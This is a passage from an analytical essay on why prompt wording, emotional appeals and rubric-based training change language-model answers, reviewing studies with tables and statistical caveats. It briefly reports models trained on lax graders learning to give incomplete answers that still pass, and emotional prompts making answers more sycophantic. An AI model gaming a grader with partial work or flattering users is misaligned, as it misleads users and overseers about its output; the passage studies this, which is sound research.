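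Training on the medical rubrics, with an accurate grading model, raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's for 78.4%. The judges were language models, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the emphasis on content caused the decline. Still, the experiment shows that training can make answers worse even as it makes them more complete.

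An unreliable grading model can also reward incomplete work. The researchers examined 53,447 cases in which the grading model marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 32.9% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In another 3%, it required a certain number of items and the answer had fewer. A model trained with such a grader can learn to give five items when asked for eight.

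Code and mathematics often allow a stricter reward, based on running tests or checking the final answer. A placeholder earns no reward if a test needs the missing lines. This may be one reason later models did so much better on Gauthier's refactoring tasks, though they were also more capable in general. Rewarding correct final answers should also encourage a model to reason for as long as that improves its chance of being right, unless the developer penalizes token use, as Lamparth and colleagues did. The amount of work the model does by default would then depend partly on the size of that penalty.

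### Models with and without human feedback

If preference optimization makes models respond to emotional sentences, models without it should respond less. Li and colleagues list which of their six models had learned from human feedback, so their results allow a rough check. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the easier tasks with human-written prompts.

| Model | Human feedback | Best sentence | Average sentence | Average, with solved examples |
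|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | No | +9.58 | +5.65 | +0.12 |
| BLOOM | No | +0.51 | −3.72 | +4.05 |
| Flan-T5 | No | +0.28 | −2.32 | +0.91 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | +6.00 | +2.49 | +3.12 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | +4.32 | +1.65 | +2.09 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +0.85 | −1.79 | +1.99 |

With the best sentence, the three models trained without human feedback gained an average of 3.46 points, and the three trained with it gained 3.72. This shows no clear pattern, and six models are too few to establish one reliably. Even if every model trained with human feedback had gained more than every model trained without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

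Vicuna and Llama 2 have the same size and architecture but different training. Vicuna gained more from the best sentence, and the researchers take this as a sign that training matters. But when the prompts included solved examples, the average sentence helped Llama 2 by 3.12 points and Vicuna by only 0.12. Vicuna is also a poor example of a model without human feedback, because its developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT and it could have picked up ChatGPT's habits.

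Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, BLOOM and GPT-4 gained less because they already scored well. That may be true of GPT-4, which started at 80.75%, but it is less convincing for BLOOM, which started at 50.33% and had plenty of room to improve.

The results fit imitation slightly less well than a learned default. All six models learned from human writing, so if that were enough, the average sentence should have helped all of them, but without solved examples it lowered the scores of three. The results don't test a learned default length, because the tasks called for answers too short for their length to change much.

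### A request for a complete answer

Many of the workarounds, including the claim to have no fingers and Samancioglu's expert prompt, combined an appeal with an instruction. Even Vogel's tips set a standard, because she offered them for a "perfect" solution. If the instruction is what improves the answer, the model only needs to be able to follow a request, which post-training deliberately teaches, and doesn't need to understand money or hardship.

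This would explain why the prompts with the largest effects in the comparison included requests for more. The competition passage, for instance, included a demand for good work. OpenAI's reminders for coding agents also seem to have helped a good deal, though they included no promises.

These tests also used open-ended or lengthy work, where any remedy has more room to help, so the size of the effects alone can't show what caused them. Nahum and colleagues also used open-ended tasks, but they promised a reward without asking for a fuller answer and found no reliable benefit. The models and grading methods differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if the request mattered more than the reward.

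But a plain request doesn't always work, as Ma and Liu's experiment and the complaint on OpenAI's forum showed. A strong default could explain these failures. In the invented example of the long table, the trained model still stopped early in most runs when given a sentence that made the starting model finish in 60% of its runs.

### A different reader

Saying that the user has no hands also changes who the answer is for. On this explanation, the model would be writing the kind of text such a reader normally gets, rather than working harder out of sympathy.

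Gauthier's unified diffs are the best example of this, if he is right that the model left fewer lazy comments because programs usually read such text. He didn't change the stakes. But his results with function calls, which programs also read, suggest that having a program as the reader isn't enough on its own.

A change of reader or genre should also alter features of an answer unrelated to completeness, and several tests found such changes. Samancioglu's expert prompt made Claude's policy analyses much more formal as well as longer, and an emotional sentence about a career led GPT-4 to put a career into a poem about the moon. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) compared sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. The positive ones made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or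 agree with the user. Diligence doesn't require flattery, so the sycophancy may arise because warm messages often get warm replies.

The same explanation doesn't account well for any effect of the date. A reader in December needs the same lines of code as a reader in May. It is also hard to see why a model asked for machine-learning code would imitate holiday messages, which may be shorter than others.

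### Prompt sensitivity and chance

Some of the effects shrank or disappeared in larger tests. The four-point advantage of rudeness disappeared when the same researchers used more questions, and emotional sentences did little on average for newer models. This usually happens when the original result was due to chance. Later training could also have removed a real effect, but that doesn't explain the rudeness result, because both tests included GPT-4o.

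A sentence's position in a prompt can matter as much as its meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, DeepSeek's accuracy was 95.42% when a sad sentence came before the question and 94.07% when it came after, a difference of 1.35 points. With the emotional sentence at the start, accuracy differed by at most 0.80 points across the six emotions. Chance may explain part of these small differences, and they give no reason to think the model was responding to sadness.

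Li and colleagues found that the benefit of emotional sentences tended to grow as they raised the temperature, and they suggest that the sentences make models more robust. Luck could produce the same pattern, because scores vary more at higher temperatures. If the researchers again reported the best of 11 sentences, its advantage over the average would grow in proportion to that variation. Comparing the emotional sentences with 11 neutral ones at the same temperatures would show how much of the benefit remains.

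But chance probably doesn't explain the human ratings of GPT-4's answers or the success of the competition passage, and Woolf's best combinations also did well with new stories. In the first two of these tests, at least some of the prompts asked for a better or fuller answer. Woolf's promises depended on the model following all his constraints, which may have reminded it of the 200-character limit.
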